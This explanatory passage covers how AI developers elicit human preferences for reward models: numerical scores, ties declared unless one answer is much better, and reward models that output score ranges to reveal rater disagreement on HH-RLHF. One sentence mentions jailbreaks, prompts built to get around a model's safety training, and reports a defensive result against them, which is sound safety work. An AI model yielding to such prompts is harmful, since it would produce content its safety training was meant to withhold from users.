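Numerical scores address both the strength of preferences and differences among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on raters' utilities recovers their average even when the raters' identities are hidden. Developers may not need many scores, since Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a fixed constant using numerical queries whose number grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. But honest, comparable scores are hard to get, since one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9. Verifiable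 rewards avoid that problem, but only where a program can check the answer.

A cheaper option, which Zhao and colleagues also suggest, is to tell raters to declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the first case of the example, the eight easy questions become ties and careful answers win the two hard ones. In the second case, the hard questions become ties and direct answers win the easy ones. The coarser labels identify the better strategy in both cases, but only because the large differences happen to matter most. If a strategy's advantage consisted of many small improvements, raters would declare ties and the labels would not record it.

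Developers can at least find out where raters disagree without collecting new labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. On the HH-RLHF dataset, the model identified answers on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Ranking answers by their low-end scores made the model much less likely to prefer harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Developers can't tell from the range which side of a disagreement cares more, but they can use it to decide where to collect extra feedback.
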